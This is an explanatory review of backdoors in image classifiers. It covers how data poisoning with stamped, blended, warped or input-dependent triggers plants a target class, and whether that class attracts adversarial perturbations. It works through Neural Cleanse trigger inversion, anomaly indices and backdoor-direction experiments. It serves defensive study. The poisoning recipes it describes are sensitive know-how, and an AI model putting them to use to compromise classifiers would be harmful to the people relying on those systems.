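# Backdoor target classes as attractors for adversarial perturbations

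## What do "backdoor", "target class" and "adversarial perturbation" mean?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9, types of road sign, or names of people. The network computes a score for every class and outputs the highest-scoring one. The scoring rule is learned rather than written by hand. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs agree with the labels on a large set of example images.

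An attacker who wants such a classifier to fail can plant a backdoor during training. The backdoor makes the model assign any input containing a hidden pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker has chosen, the target class. After training, an attacker can instead leave the model unchanged and search for an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that changes the model's prediction. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) also sorts attacks by stage, and it places backdoors in both stages because the attacker embeds them during training and activates them later with the trigger.

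A backdoored model has learned to classify nearly any image as the target class when the image contains one particular change. That training may also have made the class easy to reach with other small changes that the model wasn't trained to respond to. If so, the target class acts as an attractor for adversarial perturbations. "Attractor" is a loose term, so testing this idea requires exact definitions.

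### From stamped images to a backdoored model

The standard method for planting a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on detecting backdoors, Wang, Yao and colleagues applied it to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 grayscale training images of 28 by 28 pixels. They chose a target class at random; suppose it was 4, the class in their illustration. They stamped a white square of 4 by 4 pixels into the bottom right corner of each image in a random subset of the training set and changed the image's label to 4, so a stamped 7, for example, was labeled 4. Across their tasks they altered 10 to 20 percent of the training images, which for MNIST means roughly 6,000 or more. Then they trained an ordinary network on the altered and unaltered images together.

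The training procedure cannot distinguish correct labels from false ones. It reduces the error over the whole set, which now contains plain 7s labeled 7 and 7s with a white square labeled 4. Only the square distinguishes the two groups, so weights that fit both must make the square change the prediction from 7 to 4. This learned association is called a "shortcut" because the trigger features alone raise the target class's score, whatever else the input shows. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner, where the square is placed, is always dark in clean MNIST images, so that no clean digit would activate the backdoor by accident.

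The finished model's accuracy on clean test images was 98.54 percent, compared with 98.88 percent for a model that Wang and colleagues trained in the same way on clean data. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, was 99.90 percent. This rate should count only inputs from other classes, since a model without a backdoor would normally classify a stamped 4 as a 4 too. A customer who checks a purchased model on clean images sees only its accuracy on those images, and a difference of a third of a percentage point is unlikely to worry anyone.

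An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the whole training run. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Adding about 50 images to a face-recognition set of some 600,000 was enough for an attack success rate above 90 percent. They also proposed measuring the share of images with a *wrong* trigger that still end up in the target class, which bears directly on the attractor idea. An attacker wants this share to be zero so that, when the trigger is a pair of glasses, a stranger in a different pair cannot use the backdoor. Trying a different pair is a mild test, though, because someone who can run an optimizer against the model can search for whichever wrong trigger works best.

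### Triggers, and the classes they affect

The white square is a patch trigger. Wang and colleagues write its application as a formula that covers other types as well. For each pixel,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where x is the original value, Δ the trigger's value and m a mask between 0 and 1 that sets how far the trigger overwrites the image. For a patch, m is 1 inside the square and 0 outside it.

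A blended trigger covers the whole image instead, and m has the same modest value, called the blend ratio, at every pixel. Chen and colleagues blended in a cartoon picture in some runs and random noise in others. At a low ratio, the pattern is hard for a person to notice, although every pixel may have changed slightly.

A warping trigger shifts an image's pixels instead of adding a pattern. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) drew random offsets for a coarse grid of points, interpolated them into a smooth field covering the image, and used that field to shift the pixels of every poisoned image. The result looks like the original photograph, very slightly bent. They also trained the network on images with randomly disturbed warps and correct labels, so that it would respond to the chosen warp and not to warping in general. The same warp changes pixel values differently in each image, depending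 on the image's content.

An input-dependent trigger changes from image to image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trained a second network, a generator, to produce a trigger for each image. During training, some images were given triggers made for other images but kept their correct labels, so the classifier learned to ignore mismatched triggers. Such a backdoor can work on almost every image even though no single pattern works on all of them.

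*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) uses the term "universal trigger" for any trigger that stays the same across inputs. These triggers are easy to confuse with the universal perturbations described below, which are found in a finished model rather than chosen in advance by the attacker.

Backdoors also differ in which source classes they affect. The MNIST example is an all-to-one attack, in which the model classifies triggered inputs from every class as 4. Gu and colleagues also built narrower backdoors, including one that makes a road-sign model classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. Wang and colleagues call a backdoor "partial" if its trigger works only on some source classes. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model classify each digit as the next one up, so there is no single target class. The attractor idea applies most naturally to all-to-one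 attacks. For a partial backdoor, one can at most expect the target class to be close to the source classes the attacker picked.

### Perturbations for one input and for all inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a particular input, made so that an already trained model misclassifies it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one class chosen in advance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack for each class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

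The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) characterizes it as a multi-step variant of the fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack that takes a single step. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, write out a typical version:

1. Add a little random noise to the input.
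2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that most helps the attack. In a targeted attack that means more support for the chosen class; in an untargeted one, less support for the correct class.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in its helpful direction.
4. If the total change now exceeds the permitted size, pull it back to the limit (this is the projection), and clip pixel values to the valid range.
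5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

PGD therefore answers whether the search can find a successful change within a given limit. It does not by itself deliver the smallest one.

Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks from backdoors on the grounds that a perturbation made this way for one image is ineffective on others, whereas a trigger works on arbitrary images. That contrast holds only for per-input perturbations. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single vector v, with size below a bound, that changes the prediction on at least a share 1 − δ of all images when added to them, where δ is a small tolerated failure rate. Their algorithm goes through a sample of images. Whenever v does not yet fool the model on the current image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the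 sum back to the bound if necessary. Their condition is untargeted, while a targeted universal perturbation must make the model assign the images to one specified class.

This last kind of perturbation is almost the same as a trigger, since each is one small change that sends most images to one class. The difference is that the trigger was in the training data, while the perturbation was found by searching the finished model.

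### Measuring size, and the distance to a class

Whether a perturbation counts as "small" depends on the norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into one number. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes the L-infinity norm as the largest change to any coordinate.

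Pixel values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). We can compare painting the white 4 by 4 square on a black 28 by 28 image with brightening all 784 of its pixels by 0.1.

| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square, 16 pixels by 1.0 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Faint brightening, 784 pixels by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The square is about a fifth the size of the brightening in L1, larger than it in L2, and ten times as large in L-infinity. A patch trigger is thus small in one norm and as large as a change can be in another. Abad and colleagues note that a blended trigger with ratio α never changes a pixel by more than α. This makes it small in L-infinity even though it affects the whole picture. They also point out that one cannot always name a distance in which a warp is small.

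The *universal distance to a class* is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest universal perturbation that sends inputs of the other classes to that class. It depends on the norm and on the share of inputs that must reach the class. Wang and colleagues required more than 99 percent and measured size by the L1 norm of the mask. The *distance gap* is how much smaller the universal distance to the target class is than the universal distances to the other classes. If the target class lay at 12 and the nearest other class at 50, the gap to that nearest class would be 38. A backdoor gives some reason to expect a gap, because the trigger already sends nearly all inputs to the target class, so the smallest perturbation that does this cannot be larger than the trigger.

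Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their algorithm looks for a universal perturbation that is small enough, not the smallest one. Such a search gives only an upper bound on the smallest size, because a better search might find something smaller. The measured gap is a difference between two upper bounds, so it can be too large or too small. If the search does badly on the other classes, the target class will look special even when it is not. The same applies to trigger inversion, which searches a trained model for a small pattern that sends inputs to a given class.

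### Three claims inside "attractor"

The statement that a backdoor's target class attracts perturbations can mean any of the following:

- (a) The target class has an unusually small universal distance.
- (b) Ordinary untargeted attacks, run on one input at a time, land in the target class.
- (c) The perturbations that a search finds resemble the trigger.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and each can hold without the others.

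Because claim (a) compares classes, testing it requires searching for a universal perturbation toward every class, with the same norm and success threshold each time. It also requires the same measurements on models without a backdoor, since some classes may lie close to the others for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

Claim (b) is about the class nearest to each input. For example, a 7 might need an L1 change of only 3 to become a 1, in a model where one change of size 12 turns every digit into a 4 and no other class has a universal distance below 50. Claim (a) holds there by a wide margin, but an untargeted attack on that 7 still ends at 1. The reverse can happen with an input-dependent trigger, where each image may have its own short path to the target class while no common path exists. The choice of norm can also make one claim hold without the other. An attack that can change each pixel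 by at most 0.1 cannot add a white square, so a gap in L1 need not appear in an L-infinity attack. Testing (b) requires counting how often untargeted attacks end in each class and comparing those counts with a clean model's.

For (c), the answer depends largely on what counts as resemblance. Wang and colleagues compared recovered patterns with original triggers by how reliably they cause the misclassification, how they look, and which internal neurons they activate. Abad and colleagues work with a *backdoor direction*, the average shift that the trigger causes in the model's internal features. They define an alternative trigger as a change that differs from the original in the image but moves the features into the same region. A perturbation could therefore match the trigger inside the network and look nothing like it. A high success rate doesn't show either kind of resemblance, because the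 search selected the pattern for its success.

(c) does not depend on (a) either. If an attacker's patch covers a quarter of the image, a search might reconstruct it accurately, including its position and color, even in a model whose target class is no closer than any other.

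## Why would a backdoor bring one class closer to every input?

Wang and colleagues had a geometric reason to expect an unusually small universal distance to the target class. They picture a classifier as dividing a space of input features into regions, one for each class. In their sketch, the samples of classes A, B and C lie in that order along a line. Moving every sample of B and C into A's region takes a long step, because C lies beyond B. Training a backdoor with A as its target adds a second dimension, the amount of trigger in the input. The model classifies any input with a high value in that dimension as A, wherever it lies on the line, so samples of B and C can reach A by a short step along this dimension.

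Write δ(t) for the universal distance to the target class t, |T| for the size of the trigger, and δ(i) for the universal distance to any other class i. The argument then becomes an inequality:

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ min δ(i), over all i ≠ t

The sign ≪ means "far smaller than". The bound on the left and the gap on the right have very different support.

### The bound and the gap

The bound follows almost directly from the definition of δ(t) and uses no fact about neural networks. δ(t) is the size of the smallest change that sends the other classes' inputs to t, and the trigger is one change that does this, so δ(t) cannot exceed |T|. Wei makes a similar argument about per-input perturbations in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*. If an adversarial attacker is allowed to make the same change to each image that the trigger makes, every successful triggered image is also a successful adversarial example.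 The trigger therefore cannot succeed on more images than the best permitted perturbations do.

A trigger bounds the universal distance only if it works on enough inputs. Abad and colleagues blended a cartoon picture into images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, and one of their backdoored networks sent only 83.98 percent of triggered images to the target class. If the universal distance requires 99 percent, that trigger sets no bound. The definition of distance must also cover the kind of change the trigger makes. A warp is not a single pattern that one can add to every image, so it does not bound the size of the smallest such pattern.

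Wang and colleagues first state the bound for a single source class. They extend it to all classes only for a fully trained trigger that works on every input, and they acknowledge that a trigger may not meet this condition if it is poorly trained or if the attacker restricts it to certain source classes.

The definition of a backdoor does not by itself explain the gap. Wang and colleagues reason that an attacker who wants to avoid detection will keep the trigger small, and that it should intuitively be much smaller than the change needed to reach an uninfected class. This assumes both that attackers use small triggers and that the other classes are far away in the same norm. Either assumption can fail. The white square on MNIST has a mask with an L1 size of 16. A picture blended over the whole digit at a ratio of 0.2 has a mask size of 784 × 0.2, or about 157, although a person may find it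 harder to see. Some classes may also be close to all inputs in a model without a backdoor.

A backdoor with a large trigger can still be detected, because detection requires δ(t) to be far below the other distances, and δ(t) can be smaller than |T|. How much smaller depends on what the model has learned from the poisoned images.

### A linear example

Consider an invented model with two features. The feature u measures how much the input looks like its true class, and v measures how much of the trigger it contains. The model outputs the target class when the target's score exceeds the true class's score. Suppose the difference between them is

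- −2u in the clean model
- −2u + 8v in the backdoored model

A typical clean input has u = 5 and v = 0, so the target class is 10 points behind in both models. The attacker's trigger sets v to 2. This has no effect in the clean model, but it adds 16 points in the backdoored model, which puts the target class 6 points ahead.

The shortest way to a tie differs between the two models. In the clean model, only u matters, so the perturbation has to bring u from 5 to 0, an L2 distance of 5. In the backdoored model, the distance is the deficit divided by the length of the weight vector:

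10 / √(2² + 8²) = 10 / 8.25 ≈ 1.21

The shortest perturbation lowers u by about 0.29 and raises v by about 1.18. Its length is 1.21, and its component along the trigger is 97 percent of that. It is much shorter than the trigger, which has size 2, because the trigger is larger than necessary; v = 1.25 would produce a tie even with u unchanged.

Training can make the weight on v larger than the backdoor needs. Clean images have v = 0, so a large weight does not reduce accuracy on them. On poisoned images, the usual training loss keeps falling as the target class's lead grows, which favors a larger weight. The following table shows how the result depends on this weight.

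| Trigger size | Weight on v | L2 distance from u = 5, v = 0 | Share of the perturbation along the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| no backdoor | 0 | 5.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 1.86 | 93% |
| 2 | 8 | 1.21 | 97% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.90 | 62% |

A trigger of size 2 needs a weight of at least 5 to bring this input to a tie. The last row describes a large trigger with a small weight. It adds the same 16 points as the trigger of size 2 with a weight of 8, but its size of 10 is twice the clean distance of 5. The bound still holds, since 3.90 is less than 10. However, the assumption that the trigger is far smaller than the distance to other classes fails, and the target class has moved closer by only about a fifth.

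These distances are for one input, but a universal perturbation has to work on inputs with different amounts of evidence for their true class. Suppose u ranges from 3 to 7. An input needs v = u/4 to reach a tie, so v = 1.75 brings the hardest input (u = 7) exactly to the boundary and moves all the others past it. If the perturbation also lowers u a little, a length of 1.70 is enough. In the clean model, a universal perturbation needs a length of 7.

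The example also needs other classes to produce a distance gap. If each of them trails the true class by 2u, with or without the backdoor, their universal distance remains 7 and the gap is about 5.3. Like the inequality, this figure depends on an assumption about the other classes.

A linear model is also the most favorable case for the attractor idea, because adding a given pattern changes the score difference between two classes by the same amount for every input. In a deep network, the change can depend on the input.

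The example also helps resolve an apparent contradiction that Abad and colleagues raise. They assume that small disturbances, such as image compression, rarely change the model's prediction on clean or triggered images. Yet the trigger may itself be a small disturbance, and it always changes the prediction. They therefore require only that *most* small changes leave the prediction unchanged, which is possible in a space with many dimensions.

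Suppose the two features above are perpendicular directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of 32 by 32 color images. A random perturbation typically has only about 1/√3072, or 1.8 percent, of its length along any given direction, so it would need a length of around 67 to have the same effect as the shortest perturbation, which has a length of 1.21. The target class can therefore be very close in one direction even though random noise almost never reaches it.

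### A theorem for linear classifiers

The 97 percent in the example results from the weights chosen for it. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*, sought a general result for linear models, in support of their observation that adversarial examples resemble triggered images in a backdoored network. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, restate the theorem for logistic regression, which turns linear scores into class probabilities. It assumes the following:

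- The training images lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the images have pixel values. This leaves some directions that no clean image uses, much like the dark corner of the MNIST digits.
- The attacker adds one fixed pattern P to ℓ images drawn at random from a single class.
- The classifier separates the clean training images perfectly, with a margin τ between the score of the correct class and the best other score.
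- The margin is large enough, and the perturbation small enough. The supplement to *Progressive Backdoor Erasing* (2023) gives the margin condition as τ ≥ √2·ℓ|P|²/λ, with λ a constant, so that the change poisoning makes to the weights leaves clean predictions as they were.

Let r be the adversarial perturbation, K the number of classes, a = ℓ|P|² and b = √2·K/(e^τ + K). The theorem gives a lower bound on the share of r's length that lies along P:

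share ≥ (√2 − 1)·a / √[ (√2 − 1)²·a² + (a + b)² ]

More poisoned images or a larger pattern increase a, and a wider margin reduces b. Both changes raise the bound, but it has a ceiling. Since b is always positive, the right-hand side stays below its value at b = 0:

(√2 − 1) / √[ (√2 − 1)² + 1 ] ≈ 0.414 / 1.082 ≈ 0.38

The supplement to *Progressive Backdoor Erasing* has 2K in place of √2·K, which leaves the ceiling unchanged.

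The theorem does not support Niu and colleagues' conclusion that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger. A share of 0.38 corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees between the two, so most of the perturbation could still consist of something else. The result is still informative, because 0.38 is about twenty times the typical share for a random direction in a 32 by 32 color image. It is also a lower bound, so the actual share could be much higher, as with the 97 percent in the example.

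The theorem also covers a different kind of attack from the one used in the experiments it is meant to explain. The proof, in the supplement to *Progressive Backdoor Erasing*, concerns a targeted universal perturbation, a single perturbation applied to all images from other classes to maximize the target class's average lead over its closest rival. The experiments use untargeted attacks on one image at a time. So even for a linear model, the theorem describes how an attack aimed at the target class reaches it, but does not establish that an untargeted attack would end up in that class.

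For deep networks, Mu and colleagues speculate that a trigger activates certain "backdoor neurons" and that an adversarial attack on the same model is likely to find and activate them too. To support this, they compared adversarial examples with triggered images in the features just before the network's final layer. For a WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance between the two was 15.85 when they made the adversarial examples against the backdoored model and 48.13 when they used a clean one.

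This fits the idea, but it could also have another explanation. Many adversarial examples for the backdoored model end up in the target class, as the triggered images do, and images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features at that depth. A better test would change the suspected feature directly and see whether the prediction changes.

### Moving along the backdoor direction

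Two studies from 2026 made such interventions, both of them using the backdoor direction.

Abad and colleagues computed it in ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. The network reduces each image to 512 features, and its final layer computes every class's score as a weighted sum of them. This layer is a linear model, so the reasoning from the two-feature example applies, with features in place of pixels. They took correctly classified clean images, averaged their features with and without the trigger, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1.

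In the final layer, a step along this direction raises the target class's score a lot and the other scores only a little, so it corresponds to the 8v term. They also say that the features of clean images from other classes vary little along this direction, which matches v = 0 for clean inputs.

They then shifted the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images without changing the images, using a network with a backdoor triggered by a small white square. For each image, they measured how far the real trigger moves the features, then moved the clean features along the average direction by increasing fractions of that distance. With no shift, the model gave the target class an average probability of about 7 percent, near the 10 percent expected by chance among ten classes. The probability rose to about 90 percent at 0.6 of the full distance and close to 100 percent at the full distance.

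The real trigger moves features to where the final layer outputs the target class, so it was predictable that a shift ending nearby would have the same effect. The more informative result is that a single *average* direction works for all the images, which means that the trigger moves the features of different images in much the same way. The curve also shows that the trigger overshoots, as in the linear example, since a little over half of its effect on the features is usually enough. The fraction needed varies widely between images, from about 0.3 to 0.7 of the displacement.

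The experiment shows that moving along the direction is enough to produce the target class, but not that the trigger depends on that direction, since the trigger might also act through other features.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested this dependence by removing the direction. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. An additional class token gathers information about the whole image, and the model bases its prediction on it. Successive layers update the tokens by adding to them. For publicly available backdoored models, they computed the average difference between the internal activations of triggered and clean versions of the same images. They then altered the weights of every component that writes to the tokens:

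W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

Here r̂ is the backdoor direction, and the subtraction removes the part of each component's output that lies along it. The altered model can still detect the trigger's pixels but can no longer pass the result on along that direction.

Across 33 models whose backdoors originally worked on at least 90 percent of triggered images, average attack success fell from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 82.8 to 82.0 percent. The altered models also assigned 64.7 percent of triggered images to their correct class, up from 2.1 percent. Success fell below 5 percent for every attack except a blended trigger on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the backdoor still worked. In nearly all these models, one direction accounts for most of the backdoor's effect, and ordinary classification hardly depends on it.

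Karayalçin and colleagues also added the direction to the activations of clean images. Adding it to all tokens in one well-chosen layer sent 93.7 percent of the images to the target class, while adding it to the class token alone sent 67.6 percent. For triggers with a fixed pattern, shifting all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but shifting only the class token generally had no effect until later, when the effect rose sharply within two or three layers. In their explanation, a trigger such as a cartoon picture blended over the whole image looks different in each patch, so early layers have to detect many separate fragments, which later layers combine into a single signal.

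Both studies estimate the direction from the known trigger. A defender who receives an unfamiliar model cannot do this, so Karayalçin and colleagues state that they do not intend their method as a defense. The interventions also establish only that there is a shared route to the target class inside the network, not how small a change to the pixels can push an image along it. This leaves a gap between these results and the universal distance, because the inequality of Wang and colleagues is about changes to pixels.

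### Must other triggers exist?

If one internal direction produces the target class, image changes other than the trigger might push features along it. Abad and colleagues go further and claim to prove that such alternative triggers exist and inevitably result from backdoor training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The trigger shifts each image's features by some amount, and most of these shifts should have a large component along the average direction.
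2. The final layer gives the target class a large weight along that direction, so any change with a similar effect on the features makes the target class more likely.
3. The network compresses images into a much smaller feature space, so there should be several ways to change an image and obtain this shift. The trigger is one of them, and the rest are alternative triggers.

They call the first step a reasonable expectation, and the experiment with shifted features supports it for one type of backdoor. The second step follows by simple arithmetic if the rest of the shift has little effect, which they also expect but do not derive.

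The claim depends mostly on the third step, which could be proved for a linear map from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features. At least 2,560 independent directions would leave the features unchanged, so adding any of them to the trigger would give a different pattern with the same effect. But the new pattern could be large or have pixel values outside the valid range. In a nonlinear network, the directions that leave the features unchanged can also differ from image to image, so the argument does not show that one pattern would work on many images.

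Another difficulty is that Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region at this point as *all* features that the final layer assigns to the target class. Any targeted adversarial example then counts as an alternative trigger, and such examples exist in clean models too. Limiting the region to features that the trigger produces would make the claim specific to backdoors, but they do not derive the existence of distinct triggers for this narrower region. Their assumption that the trigger survives small disturbances guarantees only near-copies of the trigger, while their claim concerns patterns that look different from it.

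The argument is therefore an interpretation, and Abad and colleagues call it one in the section heading. It is plausible, and they also support it with a search. They modified PGD to look for perturbations that both produce the target class and move the features along the backdoor direction. On the ResNet-18 with the white-square backdoor, the search reached the target class for 99.78 percent of CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by at most 32/255, or about 0.13.

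High success alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, since networks without special protection are very easy to attack one image at a time. Niu and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model kept only 0.01 percent accuracy under PGD. For their baseline, Abad and colleagues applied the original trigger to clean models, where it succeeded about as often as chance. Running their modified search on a clean model, with the same limit on pixel changes, would be a more relevant comparison. Abad and colleagues also make their alternative triggers separately for each image. They leave the search for a universal trigger to future work, and write that such a trigger would be the strongest evidence for a stable weakness in the model.

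## How much less perturbation does the target class need?

Measuring the distance gap in pixels requires searching for a universal perturbation toward every class. Wang and colleagues described a procedure for this in 2019, and most later trigger inversion methods build on it, according to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* by Tao, Shen and colleagues.

### One search for each class

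The search reuses the formula for stamping a trigger, with its mask m and pattern Δ. The attacker chose both, but a defender knows neither and treats them as unknowns. For a class k, an optimizer looks for the m and Δ that minimize

ℓ(k, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here x′ is the stamped image and f(x′) is the model's output for it. The first term is the classification loss, which falls as the model gives class k more probability. The second is the L1 norm of the mask multiplied by a weight λ, which sets the price of a larger mask. Without it, the optimizer could overwrite every image with a complete picture of class k. That would work on all inputs in any model and reveal nothing about a backdoor.

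The procedure of Wang and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Pick a class k and start with some mask and pattern.
2. Stamp them on a batch of clean images and compute both terms.
3. Change the mask and pattern slightly in the direction that lowers the sum.
4. Adjust λ along the way so that the model assigns more than 99 percent of the images to k. A smaller λ makes success easier, and a larger one shrinks the mask.
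5. When the sum stops falling, record the norm of the mask.
6. Repeat the search for every other class.

The mask can take any value between 0 and 1 because gradients give no guidance on an all-or-nothing choice for each pixel.

The recorded size measures how much of the image the pattern overwrites, not how much the pixel values change. A solid 4 by 4 square has a mask norm of 16 whatever its color, even if it matches the pixels it covers. A color pixel counts once, although all three of its color channels may change. Sizes from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers measure the same quantity.

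Running one search per class is slow when there are many classes. For a face recognizer with 1,283 people, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early and finishing only those for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and, for comparison, 100 random classes.

### From sizes to an anomaly index

The searches produce one size per class, and the next step is to decide whether the smallest is unusual. Suppose a model with ten classes gives these invented sizes:

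12, 48, 50, 51, 53, 54, 55, 57, 60, 62

The median is 53.5. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 41.5, and the median of these distances is 3.5. This second median is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Wang and colleagues define the anomaly index of a class as

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. For the first class, the index is 41.5 / 5.19, or about 8.0. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its index exceeds 2 and its size is below the median.

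The ordinary standard deviation would work poorly here because the outlier inflates it. The first class lies only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, and with ten classes no value can lie more than 3 from it. A single extreme value barely changes the MAD.

The index measures the distance gap relative to the spread of the sizes, which can mislead in both directions:

| Sizes of the ten masks | MAD | Index of the class at 12 | Other classes over the threshold |
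|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 48, 50, 51, 53, 54, 55, 57, 60, 62 | 3.5 | 8.0 | none |
| 12, 40, 50, 51, 53, 54, 55, 57, 60, 62 | 3.5 | 8.0 | the class at 40 (2.6) |
| 12, 25, 35, 45, 50, 57, 62, 70, 80, 90 | 17.5 | 1.6 | none |

In the second row, an uninfected class crosses the threshold even though it needs three quarters of the median perturbation. In the third row, the target class is as close as before and the median is still 53.5, but the other classes vary so much that the target no longer stands out. A class can therefore have moved closer even when the index is below 2.

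### The first measurements

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four had a white square as the trigger: the MNIST digit classifier, a classifier for 43 German traffic signs (GTSRB), and face recognizers for 1,283 people (YouTube Face) and 65 people (PubFig). The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face recognizers for 2,622 people, with triggers designed to excite particular neurons.

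The anomaly index was above 3 in all six models and below 2 in their clean versions. In each backdoored model, the target class needed a smaller mask than any other class. The mask was also smaller than the attacker's own:

| Model | Mask norm of the trigger | Mask norm found by the search | Found size as a share of the trigger's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
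| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

These results agree with the inequality δ(t) ≤ |T|. For the three largest triggers, the perturbation needed to reach the target class was much smaller than the trigger, as in the linear example, where the trigger was larger than necessary. Trigger size still matters. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on GTSRB, the recovered mask grew with it, and beyond 14 by 14 pixels the mask's size fell within the range of the other classes.

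The threshold also falsely flagged 23 uninfected classes in the backdoored YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square. Some false alarms are expected with so many classes. In a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be 29 of the 1,282 uninfected YouTube Face classes. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because no class in the clean YouTube Face model crossed the threshold.

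### Fifty models per condition

Six models are too few to show how regular the gap is. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) trained 150 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10: 50 without a backdoor, 50 with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger and 50 with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger. They poisoned 1 percent of the training images and varied the trigger's position and color. They then searched each model with three methods: Wang and colleagues' procedure, the similar TABOR, and their own USB, which starts from a targeted universal perturbation instead of a random mask and pattern.

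| Search | Average norm, clean models | Average norm, 2 by 2 trigger | Average norm, 3 by 3 trigger | Backdoored models detected (2 by 2; 3 by 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 51.59 | 8.72 | 8.89 | 45 of 50; 48 of 50 |
| TABOR | 55.09 | 9.26 | 10.06 | 45 of 50; 47 of 50 |
| USB | 48.99 | 9.83 | 12.02 | 49 of 50; 49 of 50 |

The methods flagged none of the 50 clean models. The figures for backdoored models must describe only the target class, because an average over all ten classes could not be this low if the other nine had values near 50. If so, the target class needed between a sixth and a quarter of the perturbation needed for a class in a clean model.

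Xu and colleagues also report perturbation sizes for one backdoored model. USB reached the target class with a norm of 4.49, while the other nine classes averaged 53.76, about 12 times as much. The gap is much wider in this model than in the averages.

It is harder to say how close the searches came to the smallest possible perturbation. A 2 by 2 trigger has a mask norm of only 4, yet the average size found was about 9. There are several possible reasons:

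- The norm may not be that of the mask. Xu and colleagues' text uses the norm of the pattern multiplied by the mask, but their tables do not define the norm. Summed over three color channels, this product can reach 12 for a 2 by 2 trigger, and it averages 6 if the colors are uniformly random.
- The triggers worked on only 95.04 percent of images on average. A perturbation that has to work on more images than the trigger does may also have to be larger.
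- A few failed searches may have raised the average. Neural Cleanse missed five of the 50 models. If its searches there returned the clean average of 51.59, the other 45 models would average 3.96, almost exactly the mask norm of the trigger. The same calculation does not help for USB, which missed one model and would still average 9.0 on the rest.

The published averages show a clear gap on CIFAR-10, but not the exact distance to the target class or which explanation is right.

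### When a better search changes the gap

The distances to the other classes are also upper bounds, and they differ more from one search to another. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on other datasets and with VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The table compares the average perturbation norm in clean models with the average in models backdoored with a 2 by 2 trigger.

| Models | Neural Cleanse: clean, backdoored | Ratio | USB: clean, backdoored | Ratio |
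|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.59, 8.72 | 5.9 | 48.99, 9.83 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 40.78, 5.43 | 7.5 | 47.53, 3.5 | 13.6 |
| MNIST | 91.50, 6.37 | 14.4 | 44.23, 9.22 | 4.8 |
| GTSRB | 181.17, 13.36 | 13.6 | 39.8, 10.86 | 3.7 |

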